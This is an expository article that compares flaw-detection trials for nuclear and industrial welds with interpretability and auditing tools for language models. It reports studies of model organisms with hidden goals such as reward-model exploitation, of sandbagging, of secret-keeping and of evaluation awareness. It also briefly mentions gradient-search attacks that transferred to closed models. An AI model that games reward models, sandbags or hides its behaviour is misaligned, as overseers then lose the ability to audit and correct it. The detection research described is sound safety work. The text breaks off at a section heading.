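| 28 | 60% | 26% |
| 82 | 53% | 35% |
| 22 | 52% | 51% |
| 30 | 43% | 11% |
| 48 | 42% | 13% |

Teams 22 and 48 each found 56% of the flaws, but team 48 made far fewer false calls. Team 22 was about as likely to report a flaw in blank metal as in cracked metal, so its reports gave the owner almost no information about where the cracks were. Its probability of detection also barely changed with flaw depth, from 52% at 5 mm to 53% at 15 mm, whereas team 48 reported deep flaws much more often than shallow ones.

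The organisers also have to decide what counts as a hit. In PINC, a reported flaw counted if it was within 10 mm of a real one, which was roughly the error in the teams' position measurements. A larger distance would have credited some teams with lucky guesses, and a smaller one would have counted real detections as misses.

### What the trials found

Most of the evidence comes from round robins, trials in which many teams examine the same test pieces. An early US Air Force study, "Have Cracks, Will Travel" (Lewis et al., 1978), instead evaluated inspections at the service's own facilities. According to AFGROW, it showed a need for more reliable inspections.

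The PISC trials of the 1970s and 1980s used thick steel plates and nozzles like those of reactor vessels. In PISC I, teams followed procedures based on ASME's 1974 code and performed rather poorly, although overlapping defects made the results hard to interpret. PISC II was larger, with 50 teams from 15 countries, four test assemblies and 120 defects. Its organisers cut up the assemblies afterwards to check the defects. Crutzen's *The major results of the PISCII Round Robin test* reported that procedures combining standard and advanced techniques achieved nearly perfect results, while a standard procedure with a high reporting threshold did much worse. Most of the successful teams needed several weeks to process their data, though one scanned a nozzle in less than an hour and still did well.

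The NRC's *Piping inspection round robin* describes a 1981 trial at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory with seven teams of professional plant inspectors, whose procedures met or exceeded the ASME code. The teams did best on carbon steel with a stainless lining, less well on wrought stainless steel, and worst on cast stainless steel, whose coarse grains scatter sound. Two more round robins on wrought stainless piping took place by 1990. In *A Comparison of Three Round Robin Studies on ISI Reliability*, Heasler and Doctor (2003) developed statistics to compare the three trials.

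Outside the nuclear industry, Britain's Health and Safety Executive launched the Programme for the Assessment of NDT in Industry (PANI) in 1997. It recruited 20 ultrasonic operators from inspection companies, who all held a recognised certificate and had an average of 15 years' experience. They examined five manufactured test pieces and an old boiler, arranged to reproduce the awkward access of a real site. Bainbridge and McGrath (2001), in *Non-Destructive Testing*, compared the 16 operators who had inspected most of the test pieces. Of the 20 flaws suitable for comparison, the worst operator found 6, the best found 14, and the average was 56%.

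Most of the flaws were near or above the size that ASME's rules for piping in service would allow. Carelessness alone does not explain the misses, because the same operators did well on other tests. On a straightforward vessel weld with three flaws, they missed a flaw only once in 60 attempts. They also used magnetic particle inspection, in which fine iron powder gathers at cracks in magnetised steel, on five cracks that reached the surface, and missed a crack only once in 72 attempts.

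PINC drew its teams from Europe, Japan, South Korea and the United States. On the dissimilar metal welds, the results varied even more than in PANI. Fifteen teams each had 27 chances to find a flaw. Two teams found every flaw, and one found only a third. Another team used an experimental technique on some of the welds and missed all ten flaws it examined. Working conditions were easier than in a power plant, so Cumblidge and colleagues advised treating these detection rates as upper bounds.

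The NRC followed PINC with the Program to Assess the Reliability of Emerging Nondestructive Techniques (PARENT). Its first blind trial used three blocks with laboratory-grown stress corrosion cracks and a fourth without any. All six teams found all three flaws (Braatz, Heasler and Meyer, 2014, *PARENT Quick Blind Round-Robin Test Report*). Eighteen hits without a miss would show only that the POD was at least about 85%, with 95% confidence, even if the results were independent. They weren't, because the six teams examined the same three flaws. When researchers cut the blocks open, they found that each supposed crack was a cluster of dozens of cracks, which had made it easier to detect.

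### Why inspectors missed flaws

Engineers can't tell from a team's score whether an inspector missed a flaw because no signal reached her or because she didn't recognise the signal. They need other experiments to distinguish the two causes.

Even a perfect inspector can miss a flaw if the image contains no usable signal from it, as when a tight crack is tilted too far from the X-ray beam. Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, simulated radiographs of a weld with 105 cracks of varying depth, width, angle and position. Five inspectors read the images twice, in random order. The repeated readings let the researchers separate four sources of variation: the flaws, the inspectors, the combination of a particular inspector with a particular flaw, and changes from one reading to the next. Differences between flaws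 mattered most, although the inspectors also differed appreciably.

PINC found a similar effect in a second set of test pieces, which copied the tubes that carry instruments through the bottom of a reactor vessel. One team using phased-array ultrasound found all 11 of the ordinary flaws it examined but none of the 8 in two harder blocks. Across all the teams, detection depended more on which block a flaw was in than on the flaw's length, depth or orientation. A POD curve drawn against length alone would not have shown this.

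A poor procedure can miss flaws that the inspection method is physically able to detect. In PISC II, teams compared each echo with a reference echo from a standard reflector. Lowering the reporting threshold from 50% to 20% of the reference revealed more defects and helped identify more of those too large to accept. Crutzen warned that a structure built under the 50% rule would produce many extra indications at 20%, and suggested using the higher sensitivity only where flaws matter most. Adding a probe angled at 70° also improved the results, mainly because it found cracks near the surface that other probes missed.

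The settings of a computer screen can hide a crack. A digital radiograph may record 65,536 levels of grey, but an ordinary monitor shows only 256. If the software spreads the full range evenly over the screen, each visible step covers 256 recorded levels. Xia and colleagues put the sensitivity to flaws in their images at about 70 levels, so a crack at this limit might disappear. They had the inspectors view thick and thin parts of the weld with different settings so that such cracks would be easier to see. They also developed a mask that moved across the radiograph, because people tend to look at the image's striking features and skip the rest.

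Access to the part limits the choice of method. Three PINC teams tested the inner surface of the pipes, where the cracks began, using eddy currents, which are small currents that a coil induces in the metal and a crack disturbs. The POD for a flaw 5 mm deep was 88%, compared with 36% for conventional ultrasound from the outside. We can't tell how much of this difference came from access and how much from the method. Another team measured how cracks changed the voltage across the same inner surface, but the technique was not yet good enough, and its POD at this depth was only 32%. In many plants, inspectors can't reach the inner surface.

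The easiest way to isolate inspectors' judgement is to give them all the same data. In *Virtual round robin 2*, Virkkunen, Koskinen and Siljama (2023) recorded ultrasonic data from a weld once, added signals from cracks in other test pieces at new positions, and sent identical files to every participant. Any difference in the results therefore had to come from how participants evaluated the data. The results varied markedly, but participants returned only 5 of the 23 data sets they downloaded, perhaps because the task was long and the cracks difficult, so the trial is weak evidence of how large the variation is across the profession.

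In PANI, 18 operators inspected the weld around an old boiler's furnace tube. At one position, where later cutting revealed damage 2 mm deep, 11 of them reported a defect. Three others reported only a gap that was part of the joint's design, and two couldn't interpret the echoes. Three of the 18 described the boiler much as the cutting later revealed it. Only one of these three knew this kind of boiler well, and the three didn't stand out in age or qualifications.

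Bainbridge and McGrath recommend considering several independent inspections to reduce random human error. If each inspector finds 56% of the flaws and their misses are unrelated, two together will find 81%. But misses are often related, so whether a second inspection helps depends on why the first one failed. In PANI, all the operators found two of the flaws, while only one operator found each of three others. A second inspector would have added nothing for the first two flaws and very little for the other three. The Department of Defense's handbook lists the idea that repeated inspections improve the probability of detection as a common misconception.

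### Finding a crack without measuring it

An inspector who detects a crack can still make the wrong decision by misjudging its depth. In the 1981 round robin, the teams' depth measurements correlated only weakly with the true depths. PINC found that no technique measured depth accurately enough to meet ASME's code, although two came close. The root-mean-square error was about 7 mm.

These errors followed a pattern. The line that best fitted all the PINC measurements was

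measured depth = 5.3 mm + 0.56 × true depth

so on average a 5 mm flaw measured about 8 mm, and a 25 mm flaw about 19 mm. PARENT's teams also tended to overestimate the shallow flaw and underestimate the deeper ones. In PANI the slope was only 0.24, where perfect measurement would give 1. PISC II found that the flaws most at risk of underestimation were those of critical size.

If an inspector measured a 25 mm crack as 19 mm in the thick steel part used earlier to illustrate crack growth, the calculated stress intensity would be about 12% too low. The engineer would also overestimate the part's remaining life, expecting the crack to take 37% more load cycles to reach its critical size than it would.

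The best method for detecting flaws was not the best for measuring their depth. One of PINC's eddy-current teams could measure only the first 3 mm below the surface and recorded anything deeper as "deeper than 3 mm". A team that combined conventional and phased-array ultrasound measured depth most accurately, with a typical error of 3.2 mm. An inspector may therefore need one technique to find a crack and another to decide whether it is dangerous.

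### Qualifying people and procedures

Engineers responded to these results by asking inspectors to prove their ability on test pieces before they work on a plant. Cumblidge and colleagues concluded from PINC's variable results that inspectors need strict qualification of this kind. PANI's operators all had general certificates, but these did not prepare them for difficult joints. Bainbridge and McGrath recommend procedures designed for the particular geometry and its likely flaws, and training on practice specimens.

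They also cite figures from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station that tested its inspectors. The line relating measured to true flaw height had a slope of 0.42 for all the operators who took part and 0.85 for those who achieved certification. The programme may have made operators better at measuring flaws, or it may only have excluded those who measured badly, but the plant's owner benefits either way.

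Qualified teams and procedures in PINC tended to find more flaws and make fewer false calls, but their results still varied widely. In the six cases where both the team and its procedure had formal qualifications, detection rates ranged from 52% to 100%. The trial's local supervisors decided what counted as a qualification, and many of the certificates may have had little to do with these welds. For PARENT's blind trials, the organisers decided to admit only qualified inspectors and procedures, and checked their qualifications beforehand.

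A qualification test shows less about an inspector's ability than a POD trial does. Virkkunen and colleagues explain that the flaws in qualification tests are generally designed to be detectable. Inspectors who pass have shown that they can find the agreed flaws. To learn which flaws they would miss, an engineer also has to test them on smaller and harder-to-find ones.

Qualification also doesn't slow crack growth. Cumblidge and colleagues combined PINC's POD curves with a model of crack growth and found that inspecting every ten years improved safety by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.5, while inspecting every four years improved it by a factor of 1.3 to 2.1. They used growth rates for stainless steel and wanted to repeat the calculation for nickel alloys. They suggested that a plant might have to inspect its welds at every shutdown if cracks grow very fast.

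## How developers read a network they have in full

PINC's inspectors had to send sound into a pipe from outside, and a crack at an awkward angle might return no useful echo. A developer who has a model's weights doesn't have this problem, but still has to work out what the weights compute. Researchers have built many tools for this, and some need much less theory than others.

### What full access allows

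A computer stores each weight exactly, so everyone who reads the file gets the same values. Running the model is slightly less repeatable, because the computer rounds intermediate results and the rounding can differ between set-ups. This rarely matters, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an odd behaviour of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 that appeared or disappeared depending on such small numerical differences.

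Developers can record every activation for any input they run and compute gradients. A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when one of the numbers used to calculate it changes slightly. The two-weight neuron from earlier, with weights 0.5 and −1, outputs 0.5 for the inputs 3 and 1. Raising its first weight by 0.01 raises the output by 0.03, so the gradient for that weight is 3. Software can compute the gradient for every weight in a large model in one backward pass through the calculation.

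For the inputs 1 and 3, the same neuron outputs zero and its gradients are also zero. Like activations, gradients describe only what happens at or near an input that somebody has run, so they can miss a behaviour with a rare trigger.

Developers can also change a number in a copy of the model, see what happens, and change it back. An engineer who suspects that a crack is weakening a beam can't remove the crack, test the beam and put the crack back. Developers can fine-tune the copy, training it further on a small set of examples, or subtract an earlier version's numbers from the current ones. Engineers also compare successive scans of a part, but they have to allow for differences caused by the position of the probe rather than by the steel.

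Reading a network and experimenting on it provide different kinds of evidence. Suppose a developer finds that a model's activations encode the user's nationality. The model may or may not use this information when it answers. To find out, the developer has to change that part of the activations and see whether the answer changes. This experiment can work even if nobody understands the rest of the network.

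### Levels of access

Outside investigators rarely get everything the developer has. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish five kinds of access:

| Kind of access | What the investigator can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Choose inputs and examine the outputs |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next token |
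| De facto white-box | Run any analysis on the developer's computers, including fine-tuning, without being able to copy the weights |
| White-box | Read, change and copy all the weights and activations |
| Outside-the-box | See how the developer built and deployed the model, including training data, source code, documentation and internal test results |

Outside-the-box access is separate from the other four kinds because an investigator can have every weight and still not have the training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defines white-box access differently, to include source code and the training procedure, but notes that it typically excludes the training data. A model may repeat passages it has memorised, but nobody can recover the whole training set from its weights.

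Developers may need the training data as well as the network to explain a behavior. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Readings of the activations suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language. To confirm this hypothesis, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to search the training data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers.

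Casper and colleagues give several reasons for wanting more than black-box access. Gradients help an investigator search for inputs that make a model fail, because they indicate which small changes to try. This works very well on images. Text is harder, since there is no word a tiny step away from "weld", but researchers have found ways around this. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found by running a gradient search on a model with public weights, then trying the results on the closed models. Fine-tuning on a few examples is useful too, because it can bring back a harmful ability that earlier training had only suppressed.

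Casper and colleagues also argue that a model's internals can provide evidence that a fault is absent. A finite number of questions can't rule out a failure on some question nobody asked. Their example is a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If no classifier can tell from the activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to adjust its answers to the user's politics. This is better evidence than a list of even-handed replies, but it depends on the quality of the classifier and on the inputs the investigator tried. Their argument is also mostly about which techniques each kind of access permits. They did not measure how many more faults investigators find with those techniques.

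*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum, partly because the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. This is an advantage over interpreting activations, since the interpretation may be wrong. The advantage is smaller if a model represents its situation as a test (evaluation awareness) and behaves differently as a result.

### Superposition

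A network's numbers can be exact and still be ambiguous. Researchers generally picture an activation as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number, and a concept as a direction in that space. Two neurons provide only two directions at right angles to each other. Suppose that a network nevertheless uses them to represent three concepts:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

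The first neuron responds to all three concepts, so it has no single meaning. If its value is −0.5, either B or C may be present. A developer who already knows the three directions can tell which from the second neuron's value.

A worse problem is that A + B + C equals zero, so the activation (1, 0) could mean either A alone or 2A + B + C. Reading the two numbers to more decimal places would not help, because they are already exact.

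Superposition is the packing of many concepts into fewer neurons. It works because most concepts are absent most of the time, so they seldom interfere with one another. A space with thousands of dimensions also has room for a very large number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another. The method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* has the same ambiguity at full scale. It assigns one direction to each token in a model's vocabulary, and since there are more tokens than dimensions, an activation has no unique breakdown into these directions.

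The usual solution is to prefer the explanation that uses the fewest concepts, which here means A alone. This preference is an assumption about how networks work and may sometimes be wrong. Engineers who disagree about an echo can cut the test piece open and look, but nobody has an independent list of the concepts in a language model to check a breakdown against.

### Probes, lenses and dictionaries

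The simplest tool is a linear probe. A developer collects activations from many inputs and labels each input according to whether some property is present. Software then finds a weight for each number in the activation h so that

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

is high when the property is present and low when it is absent. The probe can score new activations at almost no cost. But the developer must already know which property to look for, and the probe may learn to detect something else that happens to go with it.

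In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned 20 copies of Qwen3-8B to keep a word secret, four copies for each of five words. Probes identified the word from the activations almost perfectly, even when the conversation had nothing to do with it. However, the training and test data both included activations from the same copies, so a probe could have scored well by recognising the copy instead of the word. A probability-of-detection trial would have the same fault if the inspectors had practised on the test pieces.

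The logit lens needs no labelled examples. After its last layer, a language model multiplies the activation at each position, which is a list of numbers, by a fixed table of weights to get a score for every token. The logit lens applies this table to an activation from an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing. The highest-scoring tokens may hint at what the model is computing. The method assumes that all layers represent concepts in the same way, but early layers represent them differently, so it often produces nonsense there.

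A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. It learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, and rewrites each activation as

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where most of the strengths f are zero. Training rewards the autoencoder for reconstructing h accurately while using few directions, so in the example above it would favour A alone. Each direction is a feature. The features come without names, so a person or another model has to read the texts that activate each one most strongly and guess what they have in common.

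The dictionary may also lack the feature that matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an autoencoder on ordinary text and used it to examine a model organism, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden goal was to exploit known errors in reward models. Reward models are programs that score a model's answers during training. One such error was a preference for recipes with chocolate. The autoencoder had a feature for adding chocolate to recipes, but no clear feature for exploiting a reward model.

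### Steering and comparing versions

To make a steering vector, a developer runs two prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether they describe the situation as a test, and subtracts one set of activations from the other. The developer then adds some multiple of the result, v, while the model is running:

h becomes h + αv

If the model's behaviour changes as expected, the direction has some influence on it, which a probe alone could not show. Anthropic used this method to partly suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests. The developer needs only a pair of prompts and a guess about what separates them, although the vector may also contain other differences between the prompts. α must be large enough to have an effect but small enough to keep the output coherent. A careful experiment also includes a random vector of the same length, because any large disturbance can change what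 a model writes.

Model diffing compares a model with an earlier version. The developer runs both on the same prompts and subtracts the average activations:

δ = average h after training − average h before training

The difference δ is another list of numbers, so it still needs interpreting. Bersia and Gaintseva read it with the logit lens. On the raw activations, this lens had mostly picked up patterns common to all of the model's replies, which the subtraction removed. The secret word then ranked high when a model was giving hints about it, but when a model refused to discuss the word or was talking about something else, the ranking was sometimes little better than chance.

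Subtracting one version from another also hides any defect they share. An engineer who compares a weld only with its first scan likewise misses any flaw that dates from manufacture. The choice of earlier version therefore matters for a language model, but even the earliest was trained on a huge amount of text that nobody has fully checked.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens replaces the logit lens's main assumption with a measurement. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) announced it in July 2026. A small change to an activation in a middle layer spreads through the later layers and alters the numbers in the last one. The Jacobian is a table of gradients that records how much each number in the last layer changes for a small change in each number of the earlier activation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* computes this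 table at many positions in 1,000 prompts, including the effects on later words, and takes the average:

J = average of ∂h_last / ∂h_middle

To read an activation h, the developer multiplies it by J, rescales the result, and applies the model's table of token scores. The output is a ranking of words that such an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Developers average J over prompts because a Jacobian from a single prompt would mix this general tendency with whatever the model was doing in that prompt.

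In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and introspect deeply. It only counted. As it did, the lens ranked "halfway" and "done" highly, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer.

The lens is a table of averaged gradients, and gradients describe small changes, so it gives only a rough summary of what the later layers do. Its readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the model. The basic method also has one direction per token, so it can miss a concept that takes several tokens to express. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses the lens to rank the words that most closely match a direction, and to rebuild the direction from a small set of words. The second method, like a sparse autoencoder, is designed to use few concepts.

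### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An investigator can ask it, for instance, whether the other model is keeping a word secret. The two models usually share their original weights and differ only in their adapters, which are small sets of added weights.

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, set out the procedure. They run the target model on a prompt and record its activations at one layer for the last ten tokens. The oracle then receives a question with ten placeholder tokens in front of it. At each placeholder, software adds the recorded activation h to the oracle's own activation r:

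r becomes r + s‖r‖ × h/‖h‖

The double bars mean the length of an arrow, so h contributes only its direction, and s sets the strength. Steering uses almost the same addition to change a model's behaviour, but here the target model is unchanged and the oracle describes what it receives. The oracle learned to do this from about a million constructed examples that pair activations with the desired answers.

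Activation oracles often invent details or give answers too vague to check. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) discusses another problem, text inversion, in which an oracle uses the activations to reconstruct the surrounding words and then answers from those words. The answer can be correct, but an investigator could have got it by reading the conversation.

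Some apparent failures come from the way investigators read the result. In a test for flattery, one oracle was right only 50% of the time because it tended to answer "No" to everything. But its relative score for "Yes" was higher for a random flattering case than for a random honest one 83% of the time. In PISC II, too, a badly chosen reporting threshold hid signals that were in the data.

Bauer and colleagues improved the training data, supplied activations from several layers and strengthened the added signal. This raised their overall benchmark score, where 0 is chance, from 0.24 to 0.44. An oracle trained further on narrow tasks did no better than simple linear probes, so oracles are mainly useful for open-ended questions.

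### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder uses two language models to describe an activation without needing a question about it. The verbalizer receives the activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only this text and tries to reproduce the activation. If it succeeds, the text must have carried much of the information in the activation.

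Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make both parts from copies of the model they want to examine. The verbalizer has a fixed prompt with a slot for the activation h. The reconstructor is cut off at the layer that h came from, and its numbers at that layer, after a simple adjustment, become the reconstruction ĥ. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns to reconstruct h more accurately from the texts it receives. The verbalizer learns by trial and error, writing several descriptions and receiving a higher reward for those that lead to better reconstructions.

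Untrained copies produce nonsense, so developers first train both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads a passage and describes what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of it. This gives the verbalizer a readable style, but it also builds in Claude's guesses about how language models work. In early experiments without this step, some verbalizers began producing garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. A separate penalty also discourages this.

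The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. Suppose that guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor gets this down to 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.70. The practice on summaries brings it to about 0.3 or 0.4, and the autoencoders tested in the paper finished between 0.6 and 0.8.

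Between 20% and 40% of the variance is therefore missing from the text. The DeepMind team could not say how small a sparse autoencoder's error had to be, and the same uncertainty applies here. The missing part may be unimportant, or it may include a fact an investigator needs.

The researchers also checked whether the two parts had developed a private code. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled them and translated them into French, and the reconstructions became only slightly worse. Most of the information is therefore in the ordinary meaning of the words.

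Many of the individual statements are nevertheless false. In one case, the verbalizer produced a false statement that a text about Korean historical records cited a particular chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such errors confabulations. Across many passages, statements about a text's theme were right more often than statements about names or quotations, and most false statements were related to the text's subject. Statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore advise reading the descriptions for repeated themes.

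These results come from statements about the input text, which anyone can check by reading it. An investigator usually cares more about what the model is computing, and there is no text to check that against. The verbalizer is itself a language model, so it might infer something plausible that was never in the activation.

One way to test a description is to edit it and see whether the model's output changes. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a carrot, the description at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words to fit "mouse", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the results as a steering vector. The model stopped ending the second line with "rabbit" and usually ended it with "mouse" or "house", although the edit worked cleanly only about half the time. The description had evidently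 captured something that influenced the next line.

They tested readings of evaluation awareness in a similar way. They took 50 random tokens from each conversation and flagged the conversation if the description of any token mentioned a test. The number of flags rose when they steered the model towards awareness of testing and fell when they steered it away. They flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing tests. But in one evaluation they flagged fewer conversations than the model had openly called a test. The 50 tokens had apparently missed the short passage where the model said so, much as an ultrasonic probe can miss a crack by passing beside it.

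Checking every token would take a lot of computation. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so reading a 10,000-token conversation in full would require about 5 million tokens of output. For a model with 27 billion weights, most of one autoencoder's training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Linear probes and sparse autoencoders need far less computation to run, so developers are more likely to be able to apply them to everything a model does.

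### Introspection adapters

Introspection adapters require access to a model's weights but almost no theory of what the weights mean. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a language model, giving most of them one known behaviour each. One copy played down fire risks, and another added mistakes when asked to correct spelling. They then trained a single adapter across these copies so that each copy, with the adapter attached, would describe its own behaviour when asked. A second stage of training favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones. An investigator can attach the finished adapter to a new copy with an unknown behaviour and ask it the same questions.

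The method needs white-box access, or at least de facto white-box access, because the adapter changes how the model's layers calculate. But nobody has to identify a feature or trace a computation. In the product formula introduced at the start, full access makes the evidence available, and the trained adapter is used to recognise it. The method would even count as black-box by Nanda's definition.

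Very small changes were often enough to make models describe their behaviours. In one experiment, adding a single fixed vector at one layer more than doubled how often they did so. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the information was already accessible in the models and that the adapter mainly draws it out. On AuditBench, a set of 56 model organisms, an investigator agent (a language model that audits by itself) did better with the adapter than with any other tool compared.

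The adapter's weakness is that it depends on its training examples. In tests on a model with 14 billion weights, Shenoy and colleagues increased the categories of behaviour in those examples from one to seven. The rate of correct descriptions rose from 20.5% to 64.4% for new behaviours of the kinds used in training. On AuditBench, whose models have different behaviours and were trained by different methods, it rose only from 1.9% to about 10%. An inspector who has trained on one kind of weld may do equally badly on another.

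An adapter also makes many false calls, often by reporting behaviours from its training set. Shenoy and colleagues tried one on two models that sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did worse on tests than they could. It reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of its responses, but also in 15.8% of its responses on comparable models that did not sandbag. If one model in ten sandbagged and these rates held, a single such report would be correct only about 19% of the time. An investigator could learn more from the rate over many responses, but two models are too few to show how reliable that would be.

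### How far researchers have tested the tools

An inspector's report is more useful if it comes with a measured error rate. Torrielli and colleagues looked for a similar measure for activation oracles. They compared five ways of judging how far to trust an oracle's answer, and ran each method 6,000 times on each of four oracles. The models they used were fine-tuned to hide one of 20 words, so a blind guess would be right 5% of the time.

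| Source of the confidence score | Correct answers | Chance that a correct answer gets a higher score than a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 40–53% |
| Probabilities of five fixed labels, from "very low" to "very high" | 22–43% | 64–81% |
| Probability of the answer word | 22–43% | 67–91% |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 72–89% |
| Probability of each of the 20 candidate words | 53–65% | 92–96% |

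Guessing would give 50% in the last column, so the number an oracle writes down is useless. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time and was right in 22% of cases. Scoring the 20 candidates directly worked best. It more than doubled the share of correct answers for two of the oracles, so the oracles had extracted more information than their written answers contained. But this method requires a list of possible answers, which an investigator looking for an unknown hidden behaviour doesn't have, just as a plant inspector doesn't have a drawing of the flaws.

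Filtering by agreement among samples doesn't require a list, but it leads to more misses. On a similar test, Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and kept a result only if at least 80% of them agreed. For 100 questions, this filter would reduce the number of wrong answers from about 53 to about one, and the number of correct answers from about 47 to about 18.

The choice of layer can determine whether a tool finds anything, much as the angle of the beam does in ultrasound. Torrielli and colleagues found that one oracle was right 6% of the time with activations from halfway through the target model and 41% of the time with activations from three-quarters of the way through. But for the reward-exploiting model organism, an earlier layer worked better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found mentions of its goal when they trained the autoencoder on a layer just before the middle,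 but not on one two-thirds of the way through. An investigator who doesn't know what is hidden has no sure way to choose the right layer in advance.

An oracle can perform worse when it is trained specially for the model under inspection. Bersia and Gaintseva expected that an oracle trained on the activations of a model with a secret word might become especially good at finding that word. For models that had learned to give hints, a general oracle, trained on the original model, identified the word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with other secret words and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret word.

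A linear probe could still detect the word inside the failing oracles. Removing the oracle's special training from a few middle layers partly restored its ability to say the word. When the researchers hid two words in one model, each oracle had trouble with the word from its own training but could still report the other. The experiments used one base model and five words. Every oracle did badly on models that had learned to refuse all questions about their secret, and the effect was smaller for those models.

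A likely explanation is that an oracle learns to ignore whatever is present in all its training activations, as an instrument might ignore a crack if a technician zeroed it on a cracked block. Shenoy and colleagues saw a similar effect. Their adapter described two behaviours 22% and 26% of the time when the researchers introduced them after training the adapter, but between 8% and 10% of the time when the behaviours had been in the base model throughout the adapter's training.

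Natural language autoencoders could in theory have the same weakness. If a pattern is identical in every activation, the reconstructor can learn to supply it even when the description omits it, and the FVE formula ignores it because it is part of the average. Training then does little to encourage the verbalizer to mention it. This did not prevent detection in the one relevant case, where Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built an autoencoder from the reward-exploiting model organism itself. Its descriptions still mentioned the hidden goal, sometimes even in reply to general questions.

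## What counts as a defect in a network, and whether full access could reveal it

Researchers could tell whether a tool had found the reward-exploiting model's hidden goal because they already knew the goal. An investigator examining an ordinary model first has to decide what would count as a defect, with no equivalent of fracture mechanics to help.

### Why an unwanted behaviour is not like a crack

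| | Crack in steel | Unwanted behaviour in a model |
|---|---|---|
| What makes it a defect | Metal that should be continuous has a gap | It conflicts with a specification, which someone has to write |
| Location | One place | Possibly many weights, which also do other work |
| Persistence | Remains until someone repairs it | The weights remain, but the behaviour may appear only in some contexts |
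| Severity | Size compared with the critical crack size | No agreed measure |
| Route to failure | Grows under load until the part breaks | An input triggers it in a situation where the output does harm |

A radiographer can recognise a crack without knowing what the pipe will carry, but whether a model's behaviour is a defect depends on what people want from the model. A security company might want a model that writes convincing fraudulent emails to test its clients' staff. A bank would consider the same ability a serious fault in its customer-service model, even if the two models had identical weights.

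A behaviour's frequency is a poor substitute for crack size because it does not measure how dangerous the behaviour is. A model that gets a date wrong in 1% of its answers is less dangerous than one that helps somebody build a weapon in one answer in a million. An investigator could multiply frequency by harm, but would need an agreed scale of harm. The frequency can also change suddenly. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that very rare inputs can become much more common when the conditions of use change, especially if someone is searching for inputs that make the model fail. Engineers have growth laws for fatigue cracks, but nobody has one for these changes in frequency.

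Researchers have proposed partial substitutes. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on the theory of AI alignment. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. The plan needs a mathematical function that scores the model's outputs or the resulting states of the world. It also includes an optional tool for judging whether outputs look good "for the right reasons", which an investigator could use to flag an answer that looks harmless but came about in an unusual way.

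Investigators can sometimes define a vague fault exactly by having another model judge whether it occurred. Wu and Hilton suggest that a model "writes buggy code" if GPT-4, when asked whether the code contains bugs, ends its answer with "YES". An investigator can count such cases, but the definition includes GPT-4's mistakes.

### A defect that anyone can read in the weights

Suppose that everyone agrees on the defect, which is that a certain unit must never fire. The unit has 20 inputs, each of which is 0 or 1, and it computes

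output = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₀ − 19)

The unit outputs 1 if all 20 inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Only one of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible input combinations makes it fire.

A tester with only black-box access who tries 1,000 random combinations has about a 0.1% chance of hitting that one. She would need to try about 727,000 for an even chance. She could instead work through all the combinations in order, but a unit with 100 inputs has about 10³⁰ of them. An inspector who reads the weights sees twenty 1s and a constant of −19, and knows at once which combination makes the unit fire.

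Access to the outputs and their gradients alone would not have helped. In a typical random test, about ten of the inputs are 1, so the total is about −9, and the output and its gradient are both 0. But an inspector with white-box access can also see the total before the cut-off. Its gradient is 1 for every input, so the inspector can change the inputs from 0 to 1 one at a time, see the total rise, and reach the trigger in at most 20 steps.

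### The same function in many units

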